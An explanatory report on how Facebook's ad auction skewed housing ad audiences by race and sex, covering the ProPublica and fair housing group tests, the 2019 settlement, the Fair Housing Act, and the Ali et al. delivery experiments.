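# Discriminatory Delivery of Housing Ads on Facebook and the Court-Supervised System Built to Correct It

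## How a Facebook ad reaches its viewers, and what fair housing law forbids

Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram, sells advertising through an automated system that decides which users see which ads. A landlord can ask this system to show an ad to every adult in a city and still end up with viewers who mostly belong to one racial group or one sex. The landlord did not choose this result and may never learn of it. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) ran test housing ads with the same budget and requested audience, and found that some reached an audience more than 72% Black while others reached one about 51% Black.

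The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2022) against Meta, filed in a New York federal court, alleged that the company's algorithms discriminated by steering housing ads towards some groups and away from others. The two sides filed a settlement along with the complaint, so no trial has tested its claims. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta "denies liability and any and all wrongdoing" but agrees to change how it delivers housing ads.

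### Targeting and delivery

The advertiser chooses who may be shown an ad (targeting), and the platform's software then chooses which of those people see it (delivery). The Department of Justice used "eligible audience" for everyone who fits the advertiser's choices and "actual audience" for those who receive the ad. The settlement later narrowed the eligible audience to people who had also seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the previous thirty days. Targeting is neutral when it neither favours nor excludes any demographic group. Delivery can still be skewed, meaning that the people who see the ad differ in demographic make-up from those who could have seen it.

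Neutral targeting does not make delivery neutral, and broad targeting leaves more of the choice of viewers to Meta. An advertiser who names a narrow audience has already made most of that choice. Facebook has said, in a passage the U.S. Department of Justice quotes, that advertisers who target broadly are "mostly relying" on the delivery system to find the best people for the ad.

### From the order form to the auction

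A leasing agent advertising an apartment on Facebook starts by picking an objective, such as visits to her website. That choice has a large effect on who will see the ad. According to Meta's *Bidding overview*, a guide for developers updated in June 2026, the system uses the advertiser's goal to decide which people get the ad. If the goal is app installs, it delivers the ad to people who are more likely to install the app. If the agent wants clicks, Meta looks for people who are likely to click.

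Next she defines an audience. Most advertisers can choose by age, gender, location and interests, but housing advertisers have fewer options. She uploads a headline, text and a picture, and sets a budget, either per day or for the whole run.

The advertiser supplies a budget, and Meta generally calculates a bid for each user automatically, as Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. She can set a maximum bid, but Meta still calculates an "effective bid" from that maximum, her bidding strategy and the probability of getting the result she asked for.

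Once Meta approves the ad, it can be shown when someone in the eligible audience opens the app. As that person scrolls towards an ad spot, the system gathers all the ads whose audience includes them and holds an auction. The winning ad appears on the screen. The system holds a separate auction for each spot and each user, and the agent's ad can keep competing until its budget runs out.

The highest bid need not win. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), a paper by the company's own staff, describes the winner as the ad with the greatest "total value" for people and advertisers together. Imana and colleagues write the rule out:

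**total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality**

The bid is the amount the advertiser will pay for the action she wants, here a click. The estimated action rate is the likelihood, as predicted by machine-learning models, that this user will take that action. According to an Instagram help page, these models may use a person's activity on and off Meta's services. Ad quality is a score that other models compute from signs such as how often people hide the ad and whether its wording is sensational.

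That description implies that an ad's quality is the same for every viewer, but the Department of Justice alleged that quality, too, has a personalised component. In Facebook's 2019 documentation, as Ali and colleagues quote it, the estimated action rate instead measured how users in general responded to an ad, and the quality term measured how much a given user would care about it. In both versions, the score includes a prediction about the individual user.

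Suppose the agent bids $2 a click, the quality of her ad adds one cent to its score, and the model estimates a 3% chance that Anna will click and a 1% chance that Beth will. The ad then scores 2 × 0.03 + 0.01 = $0.07 for Anna and 2 × 0.01 + 0.01 = $0.03 for Beth. If the best rival ad scores $0.05 for each of them, Anna sees the apartment ad and Beth sees the rival ad, even though Beth is just as eligible and the agent would be just as happy to hear from her. The agent would have to bid more than $4 a click for Beth to see the apartment ad.

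If the model's estimates differ on average between two groups, such as men and women, the ad's audience skews towards one group even though nobody excluded the other. A small difference in the estimates can skew the audience a lot because each auction has only one winner. When the ad scores even slightly below a rival, the user sees the rival's ad instead.

The real process is more complicated. Ali and colleagues note that platforms avoid showing a user the same advertiser's ads in quick succession, and may spread a budget evenly over the run instead of spending it at once. The predictions also change while the ad is running, because the models use the responses of people who have already seen it. According to Instagram's help page, Meta "may make adjustments" that affect who wins the auction and at what price.

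Meta's machine learning controls the agent's bid for each user, the estimated action rate and the quality score. Imana and colleagues report that Meta discloses none of these to her, nor what each user cost. She gets only totals. *Ad Account, Insights*, Meta's reference page for its reporting tool, lists breakdowns by age, gender and region, among many others, but none by race. She could therefore learn from these reports that most of her viewers were men, but not that most of them were white.

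### Impressions and reach

How lopsided an ad's audience looks depends on whether one counts impressions or reach. An impression is one display of the ad to one user, and the same user can account for many. Reach is the number of different people who were shown the ad. Frequency is impressions divided by reach, which is the average number of times each of those people was shown the ad.

Suppose an ad collects 1,000 impressions, half from women and half from men. If 500 women each saw it once and 100 men each saw it five times, its reach is 600 people, 83% of whom are women.

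The distinction between reach and impressions matters a good deal for housing, because showing someone the same apartment a fifth time may remind them of it but does not tell a new person that it exists. Ali and colleagues compared the audiences of their ads by reach, while the settlement between Meta and the government uses impressions.

### What the Fair Housing Act forbids

Congress passed the Fair Housing Act in 1968 as part of that year's Civil Rights Act. It now forbids housing discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status or national origin. Congress added sex in 1974, and disability and familial status in 1988. Familial status means, roughly, having children under 18 in the household or expecting one. The Act does not list age or income as protected characteristics.

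The U.S. Code's *Discrimination in the sale or rental of housing and other prohibited practices*, which contains the Act's main prohibitions, makes it unlawful to "make, print, or publish" a housing advertisement that indicates a preference, limitation or discrimination on any of the seven grounds. A notice reading "no children" is an obvious example. *Advertising and Marketing*, guidance from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which administers the Act, confirms that the ban applies to publishers such as newspapers and directories as well as to the landlord who wrote the notice.

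The same part of the Code forbids refusing to sell or rent to someone on a protected ground. It also forbids anyone to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" a dwelling on such a ground, which covers conduct short of outright refusal.

Neither ban fits ad delivery neatly. An ad that offers two bedrooms near a park indicates no preference, no matter who sees it. And an apartment is still available, in the everyday sense, to a person who never saw the ad, because she could rent it if she heard about it from a friend.

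The U.S. Department of Justice relied on HUD's regulations, which specify what the Act's general words cover. One regulation prohibits selecting media or locations for advertising that deny particular segments of the market information about housing because of a protected characteristic. Another prohibits limiting information, "by word or conduct", about suitably priced homes. A landlord who advertises only where white tenants will look could violate these rules even if the ad's text is unobjectionable. Under the government's theory, Meta's delivery system selects an ad's audience in a similar way, but person by person.

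### Treatment, impact and a system that learned by itself

American discrimination law recognises two kinds of claim. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means applying a rule that looks neutral but falls more heavily on a protected group without sufficient justification, even if no one intended to discriminate.

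In a disparate impact claim, the plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The defendant may answer that the practice serves a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same interest. *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule*, from the National Council of State Housing Agencies, recounts that HUD wrote this approach into its regulations in 2013 and that the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. HUD proposed rescinding the rule in January 2026.

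The government accused Meta of both. A system that learns from data is awkward for both.

Intent is hard to show in a disparate treatment claim about ad delivery, because engineers train the model to predict clicks and race can affect its predictions without anyone writing a rule about race. The complaint based its claim of intent on how Facebook designed the system. It alleged that Facebook deliberately fed its algorithms data that contained or reflected protected characteristics, took no technical steps to stop the algorithms from relying on them, and did not correct the output. It also alleged that the company recognised in 2018 that its use of these algorithms involved disparate treatment.

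The strength of this claim depends a lot on the model's inputs. If they include race or sex, as the complaint says Facebook acknowledged in 2018, the claim looks much like an ordinary one. Removing those variables makes the claim harder to make but may not make delivery much fairer, because other data carry the same information. For example, the complaint mentions Facebook groups with names like "Single Black Mothers", and a model can use membership in such groups largely in place of race.

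Disparate impact seems the better fit because it concerns results, but its first difficulty is proof. Unlike a tenant whom a landlord turns away, a user who never received an ad doesn't know there was anything to complain about. Only someone who can compare whole audiences can see the pattern, and Meta does not report their race.

Simply counting the housing ads each group sees can miss a disparity. If ads for one neighbourhood go mainly to white users and ads for the next go mainly to Black users, both groups may see the same number of ads. The complaint therefore also alleged that the system reinforces segregated housing patterns, a harm that can be detected only by comparing which homes are advertised to each group.

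The last issue is justification. Meta can argue that its service exists to show people ads they are likely to respond to, and that its predictions are accurate. Accuracy is a weaker defence than it sounds, because a correct prediction that one group will click less on ads for a certain suburb may only reflect who has felt welcome there. Meta concedes that people's preferences and behaviour may reflect historical injustice, including in the housing market, and that personalisation can perpetuate its effects. That concession does not settle how much relevance a company must give up for an even audience, and the Act sets no figure.

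### Whose decision is it?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online platforms from being held responsible for content that other people provide. If a landlord posts an ad saying "no children", the platform can argue that the landlord wrote it and should be the one held liable. This is a large exception to the older rule for newspapers.

Delivery may be different. The landlord wrote the ad, but Meta's system decided to show it to Anna and not to Beth, using Meta's data and predictions. A claim about that decision does not require anything in the ad to be unlawful. Ali and colleagues suggested that Facebook's part in shaping delivery might make it harder for platforms to present themselves as neutral publishers, but left the legal question to lawyers. A platform can reasonably reply that publishers also decide which material to show to which readers, so the protection should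 cover delivery. Because Meta and the government settled, the court never had to choose between these arguments.

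## 2016 to 2019: restricting what advertisers could target

The first public complaints about housing ads on Facebook concerned the targeting options available to advertisers. When ordering an ad, a landlord could tick a few boxes in a menu of user categories to hide it from Black users or from mothers. In 2016 Facebook promised to remove the options for excluding users by race, and in 2019 it agreed to much broader restrictions.

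### ProPublica's ads

In October 2016, ProPublica's *Facebook Lets Advertisers Exclude Users by Race* described an ad that the nonprofit newsroom had just bought. The newsroom had asked Facebook to show the ad to house hunters but exclude users whose "ethnic affinity" Facebook had labelled African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic. Facebook approved the ad in 15 minutes.

The ad used Facebook's housing categories but did not offer housing, as ProPublica clarified the same day. Within a week, the National Fair Housing Alliance, an association of nonprofit fair housing groups, placed an ad for an apartment. According to the Alliance's *First Amended Complaint* (2018), an employee made up the apartment, excluded African-Americans and Hispanics from the ad's audience, and got approval for the ad, which ran for three days.

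Facebook replied that "ethnic affinity" was not race. It did not ask users their race, but assigned an affinity based on the pages and posts they had liked. A company manager said that excluding a group had innocent uses, such as comparing an English campaign with a Spanish one. But Facebook had filed the category under "Demographics", and the U.S. Department of Justice later quoted a Facebook executive who said in March 2016 that the system "knows who is in the African American demographic".

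Two weeks after the article, Egan (2016), a Facebook vice president, promised in *Improving Enforcement and Promoting Diversity* that the company would build tools to detect housing, employment and credit ads and disable ethnic affinity targeting for them. In February 2017 Facebook repeated this commitment and said that housing advertisers who used other categories would have to certify that they were obeying the law.

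ProPublica tested Facebook's ad system again in November 2017, this time with dozens of ads for rental housing. It asked Facebook to exclude groups including African Americans, Jews, Spanish speakers, mothers of high school kids and people interested in wheelchair ramps. Facebook approved every ad within three minutes, except for one that excluded people interested in Islam, which it approved after 22 minutes. The certification screen never appeared. Facebook had renamed "Ethnic Affinity" as "Multicultural Affinity" and moved it from "Demographics" to "Behaviors", but the option still worked. The company blamed a "technical failure".

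ProPublica targeted one of these ads to the Brooklyn ZIP codes where more than half the residents were non-Hispanic white, without excluding any category of person, and Facebook approved that ad too. Deleting the racial categories would not have prevented this, because anyone can find such ZIP codes in census data.

### The lawsuit

The Alliance and three local groups then ran their own tests in Washington, New York, Miami and San Antonio. Between December 2017 and February 2018, Facebook accepted 40 of their ads that excluded people by sex, family status or both. The groups could limit an ad to men, exclude "soccer moms" and "parents with toddlers", or target people interested in "no kids". They deleted the ads after approval and sued Facebook in March 2018.

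By then Facebook had removed the racial exclusions, but advertisers could still use other options as substitutes. ProPublica (2018) found that Facebook rejected a housing ad aimed at African Americans but still allowed the exclusion of people interested in Telemundo, a Spanish-language television network. The National Fair Housing Alliance argued that this option was equivalent to a box marked "Hispanic", and that "Interest in Disabled Parking Permit" was equivalent to one marked "disability". The removal of the racial exclusions also seemed to apply only to new ads. When an employee tried to edit the Alliance's 2016 ad, Facebook displayed a message saying that existing ads would still go to their original audience.

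Facebook's position, set out in a parallel case in California, was that advertisers were responsible for their own targeting, so Section 230 protected the company. The Alliance answered that Facebook had created the targeting options. Users had declared a few of the categories themselves, such as age and employer, but Facebook had created most of them by analysing what people did online. The U.S. Department of Justice's *National Fair Housing Alliance v. Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)* records that federal lawyers told the court in August 2018 that Section 230 did not bar the Alliance's suit.

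### The settlement of March 2019

The two sides settled seven months later. The ACLU's *Summary of Settlements Between Civil Rights Advocates and Facebook* (2019), a joint statement with the company, lists five legal actions that ended together, which covered housing, job and credit ads. The housing terms are in the National Fair Housing Alliance and Facebook's *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2019). Facebook denied wrongdoing, paid $1.95 million and gave the groups $500,000 in advertising credit.

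The main change was a separate route for ordering housing, employment and credit ads. Facebook would ask advertisers whether they were placing such an ad before they chose an audience, and use software and human reviewers to catch those who failed to declare one. On the new route:

- Advertisers could not target by age, gender or ZIP code.
- An advertiser who picked a city or an address had to include everyone within at least 15 miles of it.
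- Facebook removed every category that described a protected group or seemed related to one. Advertisers could use the remaining categories only to include people, not to exclude them.

A circle with a 15-mile radius covers about 700 square miles, more than twice the land area of New York City, so nobody could repeat the Brooklyn ad. The parties could adjust the radius for housing if the facts showed that it did nothing to address segregation.

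The rule on categories banned options whose names "directly describe" people in protected groups or "appear to be associated with" them. That clearly ruled out "soccer moms" and probably Telemundo, but it would have allowed a category with a bland name whose members were 90% women. The rule was easy to apply because a reviewer only had to read a list, but it never required anyone to look at the audiences the categories produced.

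Facebook also agreed to build a searchable library of current housing ads by the end of 2019. Anyone could look up ads by advertiser or location, including people outside the advertiser's chosen audience. This was the only term that could help people who had missed an ad for any reason. But they would have to know about the library and search it, and ads are valuable mostly because they reach people who are not looking for them.

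For three years the Alliance could place test ads and meet with Facebook every six months. Facebook had to show which targeting tools were available, but did not have to show how advertisers used them.

### From Lookalike Audiences to Special Ad Audiences

The settlement also changed Lookalike Audiences, a tool that lets advertisers find new people without picking any categories. A landlord can upload a list of current tenants, called the source audience, which Facebook matches to user accounts. Software then searches a chosen country for the users most similar to those tenants, and the landlord sets the size of the new audience, from 1% to 10% of the country's population. A list of a few thousand tenants can become an audience of millions. If most of the tenants are white, the new audience may be mostly white as well.

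Under the settlement, the version of Lookalike Audiences for housing, job and credit ads could no longer use a person's age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, ZIP code, "interested in" field or membership in Facebook Groups. It could still use country, region, profession, field of study and most online activity. Facebook also had to give this version a name that did not suggest people who "look like" each other, and chose Special Ad Audiences.

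The new tool and the ban on categories both rest on the idea that a system cannot discriminate by sex if its inputs include neither sex nor any obvious substitute for it. The idea is attractive because an outsider can check a list of inputs fairly easily, and nobody has to collect data on race or decide what a fair audience would look like. In August 2019 HUD proposed giving it legal force. Under the proposed rule, a company could defeat a disparate impact claim against its model by showing that the inputs did not rely on close proxies for protected characteristics and that the model predicted something legitimate.

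### Testing the new tool

Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested whether the idea worked. They drew lists of 10,000 people with a known make-up, such as all women or all aged 65 and over, from public voter records in New York and North Carolina. These records list each voter's sex and age and, in North Carolina, race. They gave each list to both tools, asked for the smallest audience (1% of the US population), and ran the same ad to each resulting audience. The ad was for Google's search engine rather than housing, but this should matter little to the comparison because Facebook builds the audience from the list, not the ad.

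Special Ad audiences built from an all-female list and an all-male list had very different shares of women, whereas the shares would have been about the same if removing the inputs had worked fully. The table shows the percentage of the ad's viewers who belonged to the same group as the people on the list.

| People on the source list | Lookalike audience | Special Ad audience |
|---|---|---|
| All women | 96.1% | 91.2% |
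| All men | over 99% | over 95% |
| All aged 18–24 | 88.7% | 88.3% |
| All aged 25–34 | 66.9% | 62.9% |
| All aged 35–44 | 54.8% | 36.1% |
| All aged 45–54 | 49.7% | 32.6% |
| All aged 55–64 | 39.6% | 31.3% |
| All aged 65 and over | 66.4% | 48.5% |

The change made little difference to bias by sex or toward young adults. It reduced bias for the older groups more than the paper's phrase "extremely similar levels of bias" suggests, but their Special Ad audience still clearly resembled the list.

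These figures include some skew from delivery. When the source list was half men, about 70% of the viewers in the resulting Lookalike audience were men. Sapiezynski and colleagues attributed this to competition from other advertisers or to Facebook's choice of viewers. Both should affect the two tools equally, so the comparison between them is still valid.

Race was harder to measure because Facebook does not report it. The researchers made audiences from 10,000 Black voters and from 10,000 white voters, then checked how much each audience overlapped with lists of 900,000 Black and 900,000 white voters. To measure the overlap, they got Facebook's estimate of an audience's size, then excluded one of the larger lists and checked how far the estimate fell.

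The Lookalike audience made from Black voters included 61% of the large list of Black voters and 16% of the list of white voters. For the Special Ad audience the figures were 62% and 12%, so the new tool was, if anything, slightly more skewed. When the team repeated the test with 20 separate samples of each race, the Special Ad audiences were slightly less skewed. Most people in these audiences were not in the voter records, and the paper rightly calls the evidence on race suggestive rather than conclusive. Still, the lack of a large improvement is unsurprising, because the settlement's list of forbidden profile fields did not include race.

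In a final test, the researchers acted as an employer seeking more people like its current staff. They generated every possible Facebook company email address with two to five letters before the @ sign, about 12 million, and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to accounts. They ran a job ad to a Special Ad audience built from this list and to another built from random phone numbers. Men made up 88% of viewers in the audience based on the email list and 54% in the other. An employer who trusted the tool to prevent discrimination would have advertised mostly to men. A landlord who uploaded a list of tenants would run the same risk.

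### Why removing the inputs was not enough

Other data can reveal the information that Facebook removed. Suppose half of all users are women, and Facebook knows 100 trivial facts about each user, such as whether the person follows a certain page. Each fact is true of 60% of women and 40% of men. Guessing a user's sex from a single fact would be right only 60% of the time. But on average, 60 of the facts will be true of a woman and 40 of a man. If the facts are independent, guessing "woman" whenever more than half of them are true gives the right answer about 98% of the time. In practice such facts overlap, so guesses based on 100 of them would be less accurate, but Facebook has far more than 100.

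The software looks for whatever distinguishes the people on the list from everyone else. If they are all women, the differences will largely be habits more common among women, and most of the other users who share those habits will be women too, even if the software never guesses anyone's sex.

Facebook could hardly also remove all the data correlated with sex, age and race, because much of what people do online has some connection with each of them, and the tool relies on that behaviour to find similar customers. The settlement expressly allowed the tool to keep using activity involving ads, apps, pages and websites that carry Facebook's tracking code. Sapiezynski and colleagues stressed that they were not accusing Facebook of building the tool badly or breaching the settlement.

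The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that Facebook employees had acknowledged in 2018, before the settlement, that removing protected characteristics from the inputs would not be enough. The settlement required Facebook to study how the modified tool affected delivery by gender and to discuss possible changes with the Alliance. Special Ad Audiences remained available for housing ads after the settlement, and Meta later agreed to withdraw them by the end of 2022.

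### Delivery stayed as it was

The 2019 settlement restricted targeting but did not require Facebook to change how it delivered ads. The company promised only to involve academics and civil rights groups in studying "unintended bias in algorithmic modeling" and to consider feasible reforms.

Sapiezynski and colleagues found that this left a large gap. They targeted different job ads at the same Special Ad audience, which was built from random phone numbers and which they expected to be roughly balanced by sex and age. The people who saw an ad for supermarket jobs were 72% women, while those who saw an ad for jobs in artificial intelligence were 66% men.

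The old targeting options may have affected delivery even after Facebook removed them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the models that predicted who would respond to an ad still had access to records from before the settlement. People whom landlords had excluded from seeing housing ads could not have clicked on those ads, so the models would tend to underestimate their interest in new ones.

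The settlement also left more of the audience selection to Facebook's delivery system. A landlord who could once have targeted three ZIP codes and an age range now had to include adults of every age within a 15-mile radius. The budget for a typical ad was too small to reach all of them, so Facebook's software selected who saw it.

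## 2019: the experiments that found skewed delivery under neutral targeting

Outsiders could not easily check how evenly that software delivered ads. In 2013 Harvard professor Latanya Sweeney published evidence of racial discrimination in Google's ad system, according to MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad-serving algorithm discriminates by gender and race* (2019). In 2015 Datta and colleagues found that Google showed women fewer ads for high-paying jobs than it showed men, according to Ali's doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Harms of Personalization through Advertising* (2023).

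An ad can reach a skewed audience for reasons unrelated to the platform's predictions. The advertiser may have targeted one group, rival advertisers may have bid more for another, or one group may spend more time online. To separate these causes from the effect of those predictions, Ali and colleagues, from Northeastern University, the University of Southern California and the advocacy group Upturn, ran hundreds of their own ads on Facebook. The ads collected millions of impressions and cost more than $8,500. The team published a first version of its results on 3 April 2019, weeks after the settlement that restricted targeting, and the final version in November.

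### Running ads side by side

To test whether a picture affects who sees an ad, the team would make two ads that were identical except for the picture and have Facebook show both to the same audience of adults. Both ads would have the same budget and bidding strategy and start at the same time. Every two minutes while the ads ran, the team's software retrieved from Facebook the number of men and women each had reached. The team typically ran an ad for six hours on a budget of $20 a day, with clicks on a link as its goal.

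Because the two ads share these settings, the settings cannot explain a difference between their audiences. If more women use Facebook in the evening, both ads can reach them then. If a cosmetics company bids heavily to reach women, it bids against both ads. Apart from chance, any difference must come from how Facebook's system or its users responded to the picture.

A single ad's audience is weak evidence of skewed delivery. If 60% of an ad's viewers are women, that may only reflect how many women on the targeted list use Facebook, or how many were online that afternoon. Ali and colleagues therefore call delivery skewed only when ads that ran together reached different proportions of each group.

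To judge whether chance could explain a gap, the team worked out a margin of error for each ad:

**margin = 2.576 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)**

Here p is the share of viewers who belong to a group, n is the number of people the ad reached, and 2.576 gives a 99% confidence interval. If an ad reaches 1,000 people, half of them men, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. The team treated two audiences as different when their intervals did not overlap. They later switched to a slightly better formula, which did not change any conclusion.

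The formula assumes that Facebook picks each viewer independently. But a few early clicks from one group might skew who sees the ad for the rest of its run, so two copies of the same ad could differ by more than the margin of error. Running multiple copies guards against this, and the team did so in several of the experiments.

Copies of an ad would compete with each other if they shared an audience. To prevent this, the team generated 20 lists of a million random North American phone numbers each, with no number on more than one list. Facebook matched each list to about 220,000 users, who formed one audience.

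### Inferring race from media markets

Facebook reports which media market an ad's viewers are in, but not their race. Media markets are groups of counties that Nielsen, the audience-measurement company, originally defined for local television and radio. The team combined Facebook's reports with North Carolina's voter records, which give each voter's race and address.

The researchers uploaded a list with only white voters from some media markets and only Black voters from others. The white voters might come from Raleigh–Durham and Wilmington, and the Black voters from Charlotte and Greensboro. If Facebook then reported 300 viewers in Raleigh–Durham and 700 in Charlotte, the researchers would estimate that 30% of the viewers were white.

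Some people on the lists had moved or were travelling, so about 10% of viewers were outside the chosen markets, and the team excluded them. The first version of the paper mistakenly put this share at 40–50%. A Black voter who had moved from Charlotte to Raleigh would be counted as white. Such errors affect both ads in much the same way, so they should mostly reduce the difference between two ads rather than create one.

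A more serious problem is that the data can no longer separate race from location. If people in Charlotte like luxury rentals, whatever their race, an ad for luxury rentals will seem to skew towards Black users, because deliveries in Charlotte are counted as deliveries to Black users.

The solution is to run the ad a second time with the races swapped between the two cities. Suppose Facebook's system ignores race but shows the luxury ad to twice as many people in Charlotte as in Raleigh–Durham. With the original list, the ad reaches 200 white voters in Raleigh–Durham and 400 Black voters in Charlotte, so its audience is 33% white. With the reversed list, it reaches 200 Black voters in Raleigh–Durham and 400 white voters in Charlotte, so its audience is 67% white. Together the two runs reach 600 white and 600 Black voters, so the skew caused by location cancels out, while any skew caused by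 race would remain.

Ali and colleagues used this check for the housing ads, but not for the album and job ads described below. The racial figures for those ads could therefore partly reflect regional differences in taste.

### The effect of budget

The researchers Lambrecht and Tucker had advertised careers in science and technology and found that their ads reached more men than women, even though women were more likely to click. They suspected that women cost more to reach and that their ads therefore lost more of the auctions for women.

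Ali and colleagues tested this idea by running one ad with daily budgets of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50, with several copies at each level. Men could make up more than 55% of the viewers at very low budgets and less than 45% at high ones. The share of men fell as the budget rose, both in the phone-number audiences (a correlation of −0.73) and among all US users (−0.88).

The ad's content cannot explain this, because it never changed. The team could not see rival bids, so it could only infer that women cost more to reach, but that inference fits the results well. A landlord with one apartment could therefore run the same ad to the same audience as a large management company and reach different people.

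In the remaining experiments, all the ads that the team compared had equal budgets.

### Text and pictures

Next, the team ran a bodybuilding ad alongside a cosmetics ad, in five pairs. On average, the bodybuilding ad's audience was more than 75% men, and the cosmetics ad's was more than 90% women. This skew was unsurprising, but it would be more useful to know which part of the ad caused it.

To find out, the team stripped both ads down to a link, with a blank picture and no text. With only the link, the audience was 48% men for the ad linking to bodybuilding.com and 40% men for the one linking to elle.com, a women's magazine. Restoring the headline and text barely changed these figures, but restoring the picture brought back the full skew. Adding text to the picture had no significant further effect.

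The text affected who saw the ad when it conflicted with the picture. An ad with cosmetics text and the bodybuilding picture reached roughly equal numbers of men and women, while one with bodybuilding text and the cosmetics picture still went mostly to women.

The skew appeared from the start of each run, before many people could have responded to the ad. The team also swapped the pictures of two ads that had been running for six and a half hours. Within an hour the gender proportions of their audiences had reversed, although men and women were clicking at about the same rates as before. Clicks on these ads were therefore unlikely to explain the skew, but click rates don't measure other reactions to a picture, such as hiding the ad.

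### Pictures that people could not see

To rule out human reactions, the team needed pictures that software could read but people could not see. They chose five pictures they expected to interest men and five they expected to interest women, including a military scene and a rose, according to The Intercept. They then made copies that were 98% transparent, using the transparency value that many image files store for every pixel. Each copy looks blank on a white background, but the file still holds the original picture data. The team first showed some of these ads to themselves to confirm that the images looked blank on Facebook.

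They then ran 25 ads at the same time, all with the same headline, text and link: ten with the ordinary pictures, ten with the nearly transparent copies and five with plain white images. They chose reach instead of clicks as the objective because, when they chose clicks, Facebook adjusted the contrast of the pictures, which made the hidden ones visible again.

In the phone-number audience, men made up a little over 42% of viewers for the "male" pictures and 39% for the "female" ones. Among all US users the figures were about 60% and 45%. In both audiences, the nearly transparent pictures produced about the same skew as the visible ones.

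Users could not have caused this skew, because the hidden soldier and the hidden rose both looked like a white square to them, so they had no reason to respond differently. Facebook employees could not have sorted the ads by eye either. Ali and colleagues concluded that Facebook was automatically classifying the images and using the result to decide who should see them, but they could not tell how the classifier worked.

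The experiment also suggests that skew can persist when an advertiser doesn't ask for clicks, although most of the study's other ads did.

The team had expected the gap to be larger among all US users, because a bigger audience gives the system more people to choose from. The wider audiences that the 2019 settlement required for housing ads could have had the same effect.

### Albums and jobs

The team then tested realistic ads and began to measure viewers' race. They ran three ads for lists of the year's best albums. White users made up an estimated 45% of viewers of the ad for a general top 30, 80% for country music and 13% for hip-hop. One can argue, as Ali and colleagues do, that the system was working as intended here. People who like country music would probably rather see the country ad.

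The team wrote job ads for 11 occupations, from lawyer to janitor, and linked each to listings on a real job site. Each ad came in five versions, showing a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman or no people at all. All 55 ads ran for 24 hours with the same budget and audience.

The five ads for lumber jobs together reached an audience that was more than 90% men and more than 70% white. The five ads for janitor jobs reached an audience that was more than 65% women and more than 75% Black. In the most extreme cases, an ad for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% women, and an ad for taxi drivers reached one that was 75% Black.

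Eleven occupations make 55 pairs to compare, so a few large gaps could turn up by luck. The team therefore counted a gap only if the probability of its arising by chance was below about 0.0002, instead of 0.01, and most of the gaps passed.

Competition from other advertisers cannot explain these results. Anyone eligible to see the lumber ad was also eligible to see the taxi ad, and other advertisers bidding to reach that person competed with both ads. If Facebook had ignored the ads' text and images, the two ads should have reached similar audiences.

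The job ads do not show whether Facebook predicted these differences or learned them from early clicks, since a day is long enough for responses to affect delivery. The picture experiments are better evidence on that point.

### Housing ads

The final version of the study tested four housing ads: a cheap house for sale, a cheap rental, a luxury house for sale and a luxury rental. The wording and picture conveyed the price. Each ad linked to homes in North Carolina on a real housing site. A fifth ad, the baseline, was unrelated to housing and linked to Google. All five had clicks as their objective and ran for 12 hours, once with the original pairing of race and place and once with it reversed.

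Among Black and white viewers, an estimated 27% of those who saw the luxury rental ad were white, compared with 49% of those who saw the ad for a cheap house. The team found little skew by gender in the housing ads and did not report those figures.

The paper does not list how many people each housing ad reached or what it cost. But with a gap of 22 percentage points, by the formula above, about 150 viewers per ad would have been enough to keep the two intervals from overlapping.

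The luxury rental ad's viewers were 73% Black, although the lists held about as many white voters as Black voters. The Google ad's audience was about as Black. Differences in how many voters of each race use Facebook, or when they use it, could produce such a baseline. Compared with that baseline, the ad for the cheap house was unusual because it reached many more white users.

The ad for the luxury rental had the lowest share of white users in its audience and the ad for the cheap house had the highest, which does not fit the simple stereotype that Facebook would steer expensive homes towards white users. Ali and colleagues did not claim to know which feature of the ads caused the difference. There was only one ad of each kind, so the photograph may have mattered as much as the price.

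Many accounts of the study give much larger figures from its April 2019 version, which used a different housing experiment.

| | April 2019 version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| What varied between the ads | Sale or rental, price, and whether the picture showed a white family, a Black family or no family | Sale or rental, and price |
| Pairing of race and place | One pairing only | Both pairings |
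| Audience with the highest white share | Over 85% white | 49% white |
| Audience with the lowest white share | About 35% white | 27% white |

The range shrank from about 50 percentage points to 22. Dropping the family pictures could have caused this, since the team had already shown how much pictures matter. Adding the reversed pairing could have too, by removing regional differences that had looked like racial ones. The published comparison does not separate the two effects. The final figures are better to use because they include the reversed pairing.

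The early figures have nevertheless stayed in use. The Intercept and MIT Technology Review covered the April version and reported that ads for homes for sale reached whiter audiences than ads for rentals. Even Ali's thesis, which gives the final figures in its chapter on the experiment, gives the early ones in its conclusion.

### How far the results reach

The study is strong evidence that Facebook's delivery could skew an ad's audience under neutral targeting, but much weaker evidence of how often or how much this happened with real housing ads. Ali and colleagues said they could not draw conclusions about housing ads in general, but thought real ones were likely to be skewed too.

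The housing results come from Black and white registered voters in North Carolina, so they cannot show how delivery treated Hispanic or Asian users, or people who had not registered to vote. The lists also contained roughly equal numbers of Black and white voters, which few real audiences would. The ad for the cheap house reached an audience that was 49% white, but a North Carolina landlord running the same ad in the ordinary way could not count on that figure.

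The researchers ran their own ads, on small budgets and for a day or less. A letting agency that had advertised for years might get different results, because Facebook would know more about who responds to its ads. An agency with a larger budget might too, as the budget experiment shows. All the housing ads used clicks as their objective, so they do not show what would happen if a landlord chose a different one.

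The team could see that two ads reached different people, but not what the model had predicted about those people or which data it had used. Researchers later studied the causes of skew.

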